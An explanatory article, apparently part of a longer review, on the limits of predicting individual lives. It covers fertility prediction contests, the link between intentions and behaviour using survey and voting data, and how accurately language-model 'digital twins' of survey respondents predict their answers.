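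The winning models were ensembles of decision trees, an established technique in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. The team used the standard settings for its register model because tuning them had not helped. Two teams tried more ambitious approaches, and both scored 0.57.

One of them trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of coded events, then fine-tuned it to predict births. This approach should have an advantage because it keeps the order and timing of events, which are mostly lost when a life is reduced to a row of 100 variables. For births, the extra detail did not improve the predictions.

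The other team rewrote people's records as short biographies in plain English, which they called "books of life", and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict births from them. To save computing time, the team limited each book to about three pages and added a sentence with a decision-tree model's prediction. The team reports that most of the 0.57 score came from that sentence and that books without it did worse, so the score is little evidence of how well the language model itself predicts births.

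Neither result rules out that such models could outperform decision trees with more computing power. The secure environment that protects the registers offered limited time on the necessary hardware, which led one team to drop a plan for a different neural network. The simplest explanation for the results is that most of the registers' useful information about births is in a few facts, such as a person's age, partner and youngest child's age, which decision trees use well. The registers don't record whether a person wants a child, and a more powerful algorithm can't recover that.

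Sivak and colleagues also tried averaging the models' predictions, training new models on those predictions, and adding variables from other teams' models to the winners. None of these combinations did better than the best single model. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes, but all five of the best register models missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, while the best model alone missed 36%. Since all the teams worked from the same records, this suggests that the records lacked the information needed to identify these parents, though the teams' models could also have shared a learning error.

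Some of the people whose births the model missed had probably not yet done anything that would show up in a register. The best register model found a smaller share of births the later they occurred, and the decline was steepest in the first months of 2021. A woman who gave birth in February 2021 was already pregnant when the data ended and may have moved in with a partner or bought a larger home, while a woman who gave birth in late 2023 may not yet have met the father.

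### A ceiling built from biology

Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can observe how much error is due to chance. Births are unusual in that researchers know a good deal about one source of chance, reproduction itself. Sivak and colleagues used this knowledge to estimate a predictive ceiling by simulation:

1. They drew simulated people from 1,231 real women in the survey, copying each woman's age, whether she had a partner, and whether she wanted a child within three years.
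2. Every simulated woman with a partner and a wish for a child starts trying at once and never stops. She has a random monthly chance of conceiving, which declines with age until she reaches a randomly chosen age of sterility. Each month, the computer draws whether she conceives.
3. For each pregnancy, the computer draws whether it ends in a live birth, with a probability that depends only on her age.
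4. Women without a partner have no children. Women with a partner but no wish for a child have none either, except for a number of contraceptive failures assigned at random.
5. A logistic regression learns to predict births from age, partnership and intention, and the researchers score it on simulated people it has not seen.

The regression knows everything that matters in this simulated world except the random draws, so its errors come from chance alone.

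For example, suppose two couples start trying in January 2021. To have a child by the end of 2023, they must conceive by about March 2023, which gives them 27 months. If the first couple has a 20% chance each month, the probability that they don't conceive in that time is 0.8²⁷, or about 0.2%. If the second couple has a 5% chance each month, it is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. If the women are the same age, the regression makes the same prediction for both couples, and will sometimes be wrong about the second.

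The number of contraceptive failures depends on the share of all births they are assumed to cause. If that share is s, there are s ÷ (1 − s) failures for every planned birth. An estimated 17% of births in the Netherlands are unplanned, but some of these happen because a couple used no contraception, so Sivak and colleagues tried shares from 0 to 17%.

| Share of births due to contraceptive failure | Survey F1 | Survey precision | Survey recall | Register F1 |
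|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 17% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

When 17% of births are unplanned, recall is 83% because the regression finds nearly all the planned births and none of the unplanned ones. The best real survey model had the same precision as the simulated one, 91%, but its recall was 66%, compared with 83% to 98% in the simulation. Over the five rounds of the contest, the best recall among high-precision survey models rose by only 8 percentage points.

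With these ceilings, chance in reproduction accounts for a quarter to nearly three-fifths of the gap between the best survey model's F1 and a perfect score. For the register model, it accounts for 9% to 29% of the gap. The rest of each gap comes from missing information, imperfect models, or other kinds of chance.

The true ceiling could be lower than these figures, which Sivak and colleagues call conservative because of the assumptions behind them. In the simulation, nobody changes their mind, breaks up, falls ill, or meets a new partner and has a child with them. Couples who want a child within three years start trying immediately, and both partners want it. The researchers also assumed fairly high chances of conceiving, and treated low fertility and miscarriage as unrelated, although some couples may be prone to both.

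Other changes would raise it. The simulation treats differences between couples' chances of conceiving as pure luck, but medical tests or genetic data could reveal some of them in advance. Contraceptive use also varies with age, education and income, so some unplanned births may be predictable. This part of the error is epistemic, in the first section's terms. Sivak and colleagues agree, but doubt that anyone will have the data needed to remove most of it, such as biological measurements for each monthly cycle.

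In the survey, a model that predicted a birth for everyone who hoped for a child within three years, and for nobody else, had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.58. In the simulation, where everyone acts on these intentions, a regression that also uses age and partnership has a precision of about 0.91 and a recall between 0.83 and 0.98. The added variables explain part of the difference. The rest probably reflects people changing their plans, putting them off or never having a firm plan, which the simulation leaves out.

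### Stronger claims for life-sequence models

PreFer's transformer followed the approach of life2vec, a model that attracted attention when *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) presented it as evidence that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". The paper contrasted life2vec with the disappointing results of the Fragile Families Challenge.

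The model learned from Danish records of jobs, income and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015, with each event written as a short sentence in an artificial language. It first learned to fill in missing words and to recognize when events were in the wrong order. Then it learned to predict which of about 2.3 million people aged 35 to 55 would die in the four years after January 1, 2016.

Savcisens and colleagues scored life2vec with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes/no predictions match outcomes. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0. They adjusted the measure for people whose fate was unknown, such as emigrants. Life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% better than the baselines, which were life tables, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network.

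The baselines did not include decision-tree ensembles, which beat a similar transformer in PreFer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from treating lives as sequences and how much from weak baselines. The best PreFer models also had higher MCCs, 0.52 for the registers and 0.72 for the survey, although Sivak and colleagues call their predictions only moderately accurate. Deaths and births are different outcomes with different base rates, so the higher MCCs do not show that births are easier to predict. But the two papers seem to differ more in how they describe their models' accuracy than in how well the models predict individual lives.

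What an MCC of 0.41 means for one person also depends on the base rate. If half of the people in a test sample die, a model that correctly classifies 70% of those who die and 70% of those who survive scores about 0.4. If 100 in 10,000 die, a model that flags 100 people, 41 of whom die, also scores about 0.4. The second model misses 59 of the 100 deaths, and 59 of the 100 people it flags survive.

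*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the lives of about 52,000 people in a long-running German household survey and tested it on another 13,000. Given a person's history up to some point, the model predicted which of 20 types of event, such as marriage, a job change or a diagnosis, would come next. It was right 61.6% of the time. The best baseline, a decision-tree ensemble, was right 58.2% of the time, so the language model made only 8% fewer errors.

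The advantage was much larger, 35.3% compared with 15.0% for the decision trees, when the model also had to predict the person's age at the event. The abstract reports a threefold improvement, but 35.3% is only 2.4 times 15.0%, and the comparison was probably unfair to the decision trees. They predicted the age with a regression, which estimates an average. If an event follows immediately for half of a group and four years later for the other half, the regression predicts two years and is never exactly right. A language model can predict either of the two times and be right for half of the group.

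Some events were also predictable from how they were defined or recorded. In the German data, the end of military service nearly always follows its start, and the researchers entered a retirement at age 67 for anyone with no record of early retirement. Predicting what comes next is also easier than predicting whether something will happen by a certain date, because the model is given the fact that another event occurs.

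LifeSentence did better than the baselines on deaths. When the next event was a death, it predicted this 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the decision trees. When it missed a death, it usually predicted a diagnosis instead. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the model predicted a death that did not occur, so its precision is unknown. They warn that the model produces a single future without a reliable probability, and that this has to change before anyone uses it to make predictions about individuals.

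### Ranking people by risk

A model may rank people well by how likely they are to have a child or die, even if it can't predict whether a particular person will. The usual measure of ranking, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who experienced the event than to one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. PreFer's best register model had an AUC of 0.89, so it would score the future parent higher in about nine out of ten such pairs. Yet 45% of the people it predicted would have a child did not.

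The same distinction applies to life2vec. It arranged people on a continuum from low to high risk of death. People in the high-risk region were much more likely to die, but some people in low-risk regions died too. Savcisens and colleagues looked up the five deaths in and nearest to one low-risk region. The causes were two accidents, a brain tumor, a cervical cancer and a heart attack. Hospital and job records may contain no warning of any of these.

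Recent work on lifespans points the same way. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), Breen and Seltzer used U.S. census data linked to death records to test how well people's social and economic circumstances in early adulthood predict how long they live. In N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, they conclude that the differences between groups are substantial but that mortality is "a highly stochastic process". Their data can't fully support the second conclusion, because a census does not record blood pressure or what somebody will die of, so poor predictions could reflect missing information as much as chance.

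*The Limits of Predicting Individual-Level Longevity* (Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues, 2026) used richer data, with more than 150 features, including health history and habits, from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. It compared 12 statistical and machine-learning models, which ranked people by risk fairly well but left most of the differences in lifespan unexplained. Machine learning was not significantly more accurate than the classical methods, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2026).

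## Asking people what they will do

Dutch registers hold almost nothing about what people plan to do, and much of the survey's advantage over them in PreFer came from questions about wanting a child. Asking people also costs little. Researchers can treat the answers as people's forecasts of their own behavior and score them like any other forecasts.

### Measuring an intention

Psychologists define a behavioral intention as an instruction people give themselves to do a particular thing. They usually measure it by asking how strongly a person agrees with a statement such as "I intend to go to the gym at least twice a week". Later they measure what the person did and calculate how strongly the two are correlated.

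A question about what someone intends to do has to match the outcome it is used to predict. Suppose Maria says in December that she intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, and her gym then counts her visits in the first week of March. If she is cycling to work instead, she will appear to have broken her intention when she has kept it. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the question and the outcome share the same target, action, context and time. Asking Maria whether she intends to attend this Friday's fitness course, then checking Friday's attendance, meets all four conditions.

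Paschal Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002) combined ten earlier meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behavior. At that correlation, a straight-line prediction from intention alone has an R² of 0.28 and cuts the typical error by 15% compared with predicting the average for everyone. A newer review, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), puts the average correlation at 0.42 across 465 studies, which gives an R² of 0.18 and cuts the error by 9%. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 for exercise alone.

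Part of this correlation reflects what people already do. If Maria goes three times a week, she will probably say that she intends to go and then go, so her answer adds little to a prediction based on her attendance record. When researchers held past behavior constant, the average correlation fell to 0.22 in the 239 studies that allowed the comparison. At that level, intentions account for about 5% of the variation that past behavior leaves unexplained.

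### Changing an intention

A correlation also can't show what would happen if somebody changed Maria's mind. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36, relative to the comparison groups.

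If the correlation of 0.53 were entirely causal, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations would raise behavior by 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35 standard deviations, almost exactly what the experiments found. This result therefore doesn't support the interpretation in Prestwich (2015) that intentions control behavior less than the correlations had suggested.

Another set of experiments gives a better reason to doubt that the correlation is all causal. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments whose treatments barely changed intentions (0.07), yet behavior still rose by 0.20. The treatments must have worked partly in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident. Compared with these 15, the other set raised intentions by an extra 0.59 and behavior by an extra 0.16, or 0.27 per unit of intention, about half of what the correlation implies. The comparison is rough, because the treatments surely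 differed in other respects. In 11 experiments on physical activity that Conner and Norman describe, the ratio was similar, with intentions rising by 0.45 and activity by only 0.15.

Someone who only wants to predict Maria's visits can ignore all this, since an intention can be a useful feature without causing anything.

### Intending without acting, and acting without intending

Averages like these hide two different errors. Some people say they will do something and don't, and others say they won't and do. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) measured both by matching telephone surveys to public records of who voted. In one survey, callers asked registered voters in New Jersey whether they planned to vote in the 2009 general election, which was at most five days away. The numbers below are calculated from the percentages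 and rounded.

| | Voted | Did not vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would vote | 4,030 | 4,770 | 8,800 |
| Said they would not | 920 | 2,230 | 3,150 |

Of those who said they would vote, 54% did not, and 29% of those who said they would not vote did. Taking everybody at their word would have been right for 52% of these people, while predicting that nobody would vote would have been right for 59%. The self-predictions had an F1 score of 0.59, the same as predicting that everybody would vote.

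Turnout was hard to predict in the New Jersey survey because it covered only Black and Hispanic voters who had turned out in 2008 but not in 2006, and left out anyone who had already voted. In surveys before the 2008 presidential election, 87% of people who said they were "almost certain" to vote did so, but so did more than half of the 201 who said they would not. About 84% of that sample voted, so a "yes" was very likely to be right and a "no" was likely to be wrong. Some people may have said no to get off the phone, and the interviewers did stop after that answer. Others may have been expressing disgust with politics, or may not have foreseen that a campaign or a friend would persuade them to vote.

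For most behaviors that psychologists study, the larger problem is people who intend to act and don't. The standard measure of the intention-behavior gap is the share of people intending to act who fail to do so. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) estimates that people carry out their intentions about half of the time. Jekauc and colleagues cite a gap of 46% for physical activity, but more than 70% under a second definition, the share of variation in behavior that intentions do not explain.

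The timing of the measurement also matters. *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of 1,670 students, reports a gap of only 35% for exercise, but the students described how active they already were, so the result is closer to a description of the present than to a test of a forecast.

Much of the gap between what people intend and what they do comes from forgetting. According to Prestwich, 70% of the women who had intended to examine their breasts but hadn't said that they forgot. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young people forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. People also miss the chance to act, put the task off, or see it differently when the time comes. For example, patients who worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even if they strongly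 intended to go.

### When other people or the record do better

Cornell students sell daffodils each year for the American Cancer Society. About a month before one sale, the psychologist Nicholas Epley asked some 250 students whether they would buy one. According to a press account, *science behind holier than thou* (2010), more than 80% said yes, but they expected only about half of the others to. Their guess about the others was close, but far fewer of them bought a daffodil than had said they would. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) uses this to test whether people who think themselves more generous than their peers are wrong about themselves or about their peers, and finds that they are mostly wrong about themselves.

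The students had estimated an average, which does not show which students will buy. Magazine articles often overlook this when they say that people predict others better than they predict themselves, and The Psychologist, a British magazine, uses nearly those words. Suppose 80 of 100 students say that they will buy a daffodil and 50 do, all of them among the 80. Taking everyone at their word is wrong for 30 people, an average squared error of 0.30. Giving everyone a 50% chance, as an outsider who knew only the average would, reduces the error to 0.25. But giving a 62.5% chance to those who said yes and none to those who said no reduces it to 0.19. Once corrected for optimism, the students' answers contain information about individuals that the average lacks.

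Outsiders who know something about a person's past can also predict that person's behavior better than the person can. The forum post *Others’ predictions of your performance are usually more accurate* describes a 2012 experiment by Helzer and Dunning in which students predicted their own next exam grade, and an anonymous peer who knew only an earlier score predicted it more accurately. The post attributes this to people giving too much weight to their plans and too little to their past results. MacDonald and Ross reported in 1999 that students' roommates and parents, who knew the couple but had less reason to be hopeful, predicted whether a dating relationship would last better than the students themselves did.

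People tend to underestimate how long a task will take them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in the 1970s, and Buehler, Griffin and Ross found it in undergraduates' predictions about their coursework in 1994. A student whose last four essays took 8, 9, 11 and 12 days may still expect to finish the next one in five, because she imagines the steps but not the interruptions. The average of the four, ten days, is a better forecast. She may do better to aim for five, though, since Sheeran and Webb cite evidence that people who set optimistic goals put in more effort and perform better.

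Rogers and Aida could directly compare self-prediction with the record. The table gives a version of R² for yes/no outcomes. All the models also used age and gender.

| Election | Stated plan | Past votes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. presidential, 2008 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Wisconsin recall, 2011 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The Wisconsin survey tested whether people predict badly because they don't think of their own record. Before asking for predictions, it asked a random half of respondents whether they had voted in a similar election that April. About 80% remembered correctly, but the reminder didn't make predictions more accurate. Of those asked about April first, 80.4% predicted their turnout correctly, compared with 80.3% of the rest. People seem to remember whether they voted but not to use that when they predict.

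Strangers on the phone can sometimes tell which people will do what they say. *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, by Rogers, reports two studies with 4,463 and 3,064 people, in which most people who said they would vote did not. Among the people who said they would vote, those the callers rated "100% likely to vote" were twice as likely to vote as those they rated unlikely. The callers were picking up nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception, so some of these people probably had doubts they didn't mention.

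### What makes an answer more reliable

The best-supported sign that an intention will predict behavior is that it stays the same over time. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intention correlated with behavior at 0.60 for people whose intentions were relatively stable and 0.27 for people whose intentions were relatively unstable. Other features, such as certainty and expecting to regret not acting, seem to help mainly by making the intention more stable. This suggests asking twice, some weeks apart, and trusting the answer more if it hasn't changed.

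Many intentions do change. Jekauc and colleagues report that about half of the variation in people's intentions to be active, and more than three-quarters of the variation in their daily activity, came from the same person differing from one day to the next. So a correlation between intention and attendance across members of a gym does not show that Maria goes more often in the weeks when she intends to. She might go every Tuesday whatever she intends.

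Asking people shortly before an event leaves their intentions less time to change, but this is not enough to make their answers reliable. In the New Jersey survey, callers asked people within five days of the election whether they would vote, and most of those who said yes did not vote.

Specific plans help more. In an if-then plan, a person names a situation and a response, such as "If it is Tuesday and I am leaving work, then I will drive to the gym." Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people who made such plans did better than people who only formed an intention, with a d of 0.65. Researchers had told most of these people to make a plan, so the result is weaker evidence that someone who already has one is easier to predict. In *From Intention to Enactment*, students who were active as intended reported more planning than the others, but they described their planning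 and their activity at the same time.

Sheeran and Webb describe findings in which intentions predict behavior best at moderate levels of experience. A person who has never tried something does not know how hard it is, so some experience makes intentions steadier and more accurate. With much more experience, the behavior becomes automatic, and a familiar time, place or person sets it off without any decision. For a daily habit, a predictor should look at the person's record and check that their surroundings have not changed. If Maria goes to the gym on her way home from work, a new job could end the habit even if she still intends to go.

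### Asking can change the outcome

Asking people what they will do can also remind or nudge them to do it, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. In an experiment by Williams, Block and Fitzsimons (2006), asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. The students reported their own exercise, so some of the increase may come from wanting to look consistent. Conner and Norman cite studies in which asking people how much they would regret not acting strengthened the link between their intentions and their later attendance at sports centers and cervical screening.

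The wording of the question can also matter. The New Jersey callers asked some people whether they planned "to vote" and others whether they planned "to be a voter", which stressed identity. Turnout was 1.2 percentage points higher in the second group.

Asking people about their plans can change what they do, which makes the accuracy of their answers harder to score. If a gym asks all its members in December about their plans and then counts their visits in March, it learns how accurate the answers are among members who have been asked. To find out whether asking changed the visits, it would have to leave a random group of members unasked. If asking increased visits, a model trained on those visits will predict too many for members who weren't asked.

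### Turning an answer into a probability

A predictor should treat a person's "yes" as one feature among others and look up how often people with the same answer and the same record went on to act. The table does this with Rogers and Aida's New Jersey data. It shows the share of people who voted in 2009, by what they said they would do and how many of two earlier New Jersey elections they had voted in.

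| Earlier votes | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% |
| One | 60% | 49% |
| Two | 80% | 66% |

People who had voted twice and said no were more likely to vote than people who had never voted in those elections and said yes. At every level of past voting, people who said yes were 11 to 16 percentage points more likely to vote than those who said no, but knowing their answer hardly ever changed the best guess. For the 11,054 people in these six groups, guesses based on past votes and the stated plan would have been right 64.0% of the time, compared with 63.9% for guesses based on past votes alone and 57.6% for predicting that nobody would vote.

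Asking people what they will do should add more when there is no record to consult, as with a first child or a new job, and when they have just decided to do something unlike anything they have done before. People can't report what they don't know, such as whether they will be ill next week or how the decision will feel when it comes. In New Jersey, 1,318 people told callers that they did not know whether they would vote, and 42% of them voted, almost exactly the rate for the whole sample. Only 46% of the people who said they would vote did so, so many of them probably didn't know either.

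## Simulating a particular person with a language model

Most of the methods so far learn from people who have already faced the outcome. Predicting who will have a child, for example, requires records of people who did and people who didn't. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has learned from an enormous amount of text how people's circumstances and opinions tend to go together. A researcher can therefore create a "digital twin" of a person by describing them to the model and asking how they would answer a question, even one that nobody has answered before.

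### Building a digital twin

Researchers give the model very different amounts of detail about the person. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) built some digital twins of older Europeans from seven demographic facts, such as country, age and income, and others from about 175 answers to a survey on health and retirement. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from Columbia University, holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Participants took nearly two and a half hours on average to answer them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation" because no set of answers fully captures a person.

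The study by Park and colleagues, led from Stanford University, added an interview in which each of the 1,052 participants talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. It asked 99 scripted questions about their lives and opinions and made up an average of 82 follow-up questions. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey (GSS) and a personality questionnaire, played five games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

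The researchers simulated each person as follows:

1. They wrote an instruction telling the model that it was "simulating a specific real survey respondent".
2. Below it they pasted the interview transcript, the person's survey answers, or both.
3. They added up to four new questions with their answer options.
4. The model, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, had to pick one of the options for each question.
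5. A program compared its choices with the person's own answers.

The result depends heavily on what researchers leave out of step 2. Park and colleagues removed the answers to the GSS questions they were predicting. For the personality test, they removed every answer about the trait in question. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that repeated interview questions, leaving 150 for the test.

These rules still leave questions closely related to the target question in the prompt. When the model predicts whether somebody thinks sex before marriage is wrong, the prompt may include that person's view of sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. The researchers estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one in ten of the test questions and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who says she is studying full time probably doesn't have a supervisor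 at work. Using this information is fair, but it makes the task closer to filling gaps in a well-covered subject than to predicting something new.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, adjusting its weights with examples of people and their answers. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, on some participants' data and their answers to the test questions, then scored it on the other participants. This method loses the main advantage of a language model, because researchers must first ask several hundred people the question.

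### What the Stanford-led study found

The study first appeared in 2024, and the figures below come from its November 2026 revision. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures and explained below the table.

| Method | GSS answers right | Ratio to retest agreement | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
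| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The twin given the interview and surveys predicted 72.8% of answers correctly, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time on a retest. The twin's accuracy is therefore 92% of retest agreement. However, always guessing the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of retest agreement. The twin is 13.5 percentage points above that baseline and retest agreement is 20.2 points above it, so the twin closes 67% of the gap between the baseline and retest agreement.

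The 67% figure may be too high, because retest agreement is not the upper limit on accuracy. Under the first section's simple model, a predictor that knew everybody's usual answers would score between 79.5% and 88%. If it scored 88%, the twin would have covered 13.5 of 28.7 points, or 47%.

The often-quoted 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people give the same answers on a retest. It comes from the 2024 version, which used an older model, GPT-4o. If people repeat 79.5% of their answers, a ratio of 85% means that the model predicts about 68% of answers correctly.

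Still, the twins did learn something about individuals. A decision-tree model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions scored 72.6%, and the best twin did about as well without those answers. I think this is the study's most impressive result.

Long interviews were only somewhat better than short ones. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving about 24 minutes of interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved three-quarters of the gain over demographic facts. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, which suggests that the model mostly used what people said rather than how they said it.

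The test also barely looks ahead in time. People filled in the surveys in the same wave as they gave the answers to be predicted, so a passing mood could have affected both. The best twin was right 72.8% of the time on those answers and 70.7% of the time on the answers people gave two weeks later. The twin that used only survey answers lost more accuracy than the twin that used only the interview, which fits the idea that mood played a part.

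Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the subject. Three cofounded Simile, which simulates human behavior with AI, another holds equity in it, and a fifth cofounded a similar company. They report that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the initial analyses before either company was founded, and made the revisions after both were. Other academics can apply for the survey answers, but the interview transcripts remain private, so nobody outside the team can check the interview results from scratch.

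### Choices with money at stake

In one of the five games, each participant had $5 to divide with a stranger, who had to accept whatever the participant decided. In another, four people each had $4 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally among them. Participants knew that one of the games, chosen at random, would determine a real bonus.

Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the predicted and the actual choice. Predictions that used the sample average for everybody were off by 0.28. Twins given demographic facts were off by 0.27, twins given interviews by 0.28, and twins given interviews and surveys by 0.29. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. If the errors were the same size in the $5 game, the twin given interviews and surveys would be off by about $1.45,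 the sample average by $1.40 and the person's own earlier choice by $1.05.

Two hours of conversation and hundreds of survey answers did not help to predict what people did with a few dollars. The fine-tuned model had a smaller error, 0.24, but only by giving nearly everybody the same answer. The best single guess on this measure is the median, so a model can do better than guessing the average without distinguishing between people.

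The researchers suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they value, but not how those values turn into behavior when money or reputation is at stake. The previous section described a similar gap between what people intend and what they do. The twins also came closer than people did to the choices that would earn the most money, and the extra information did not change this. But the games were artificial and the stakes were small, and the study has no data on larger decisions such as changing jobs.

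### Asking the twins something new

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a Columbia-led team (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave digital twins a harder test. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes toward hiring algorithms. The twins were given the same questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with each person's earlier answers in the prompt.

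The team scored accuracy by dividing the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If Maria answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The team also calculated, for each outcome, how strongly the twins' answers correlated with the people's.

| What the model had | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
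|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The correlation improved to 0.20, which is still low. By the square-root rule from the first section, a straight-line prediction from answers with that correlation would cut the typical error by only 2%. People's own stated intentions, with a correlation of 0.42, would cut it by 9%. Changing the settings raised the correlation to 0.23 at best, and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

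Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers:

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own.
- They relied on stereotypes. A twin with 500 answers was much closer to one with only demographic facts than to the real person.
- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
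- They leaned in particular directions. Twins were more likely than their humans to believe that people are fair, and more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- They were too rational and knew too much. On questions with correct answers, such as those about marketplace fees, they showed nearly perfect knowledge.

The twins also reproduced a well-known psychological effect when the question came from a famous published experiment, but not when the researchers tested the same effect in a new way. The original experiment was probably described in the model's training data, so a twin that passes a classic test may be repeating what was published about it.

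The Stanford-led revision checked some of the same problems with a newer model. Twins given only demographic facts still agreed more often with a generic simulation (75%) than with the person they simulated (61%). Twins given interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). But Park and colleagues tested those twins mainly on social attitudes, a subject on which the prompt already included many of the person's answers. Nobody has reported giving Opus 5.5 the Columbia questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from easier questions.

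### Why two correlations tell different stories

The 2024 version of the Stanford-led study reported much higher correlations than the Columbia-led test. Peng and colleagues point out that much of the difference comes from the direction in which each team calculated the correlations. Suppose three gym members rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and a simulated twin gives the average answer for everyone.

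| | "Exercise is good for me" | "I enjoy exercise" | "I would pay double for this gym" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Tom | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Twin's answer for all three | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation can also be calculated across questions, separately for each person. Comparing Maria's row (7, 3, 2) with the twin's (6, 4, 2) gives 0.94. The correlation is 0.99 for Tom and 0.87 for Ana. The twin's accuracy by the Columbia formula is 89%. These scores are high even though the twin's answers don't show who enjoys exercise most.

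The correlation across people is calculated separately for each question. For "I enjoy exercise", it compares three people's answers of 3, 4 and 5 with their twins' answers of 4, 4 and 4. The twins' answers are all the same, so they don't help predict who will answer higher, and Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero in such cases.

The correlation across questions is high because nearly everybody agrees more with the first statement than with the last. It measures how well the twin predicts which statements people tend to agree with, and a model can learn that from text without any information about Maria. If the gym wants to know which members would pay double, it needs the correlation across people.

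Park and colleagues' personality results show that a high correlation can be misleading. Twins given only demographic facts had an average correlation of 0.73 with the people they simulated across the five personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. The best-informed twins did better, with an error of 0.47, compared with 0.30 when people retook the test themselves.

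A twin can also get better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A twin with demographic facts predicts 3 for both, and a better-informed twin predicts 3 and 5. Both are off by one point on average, but only the better-informed twin puts the two people in the right order. That might be useful to a bank that wants to rank customers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what one person will say.

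### How much of a person the twins capture

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares published predictions from language-model twins with the average of other people's answers to each question, using four datasets that include Twin-2K-500 and the Columbia studies. The average was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

This explains why two studies of the same twins reached opposite conclusions. Twin-2K-500 reported that its twins reached 88% of retest agreement, the figure cited in the first section, and this made them look good. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that test, the twins reach 89.0% of retest agreement, but the average answer reaches 92.6%.

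The comparison slightly favors the average, which is only available after other people have answered the question. A company that wants reactions to a product nobody has seen doesn't have that average. But asking a few dozen people costs little compared with collecting 500 answers from each customer, and a company that has asked them has reason to pay for the twins only if they improve on the average.

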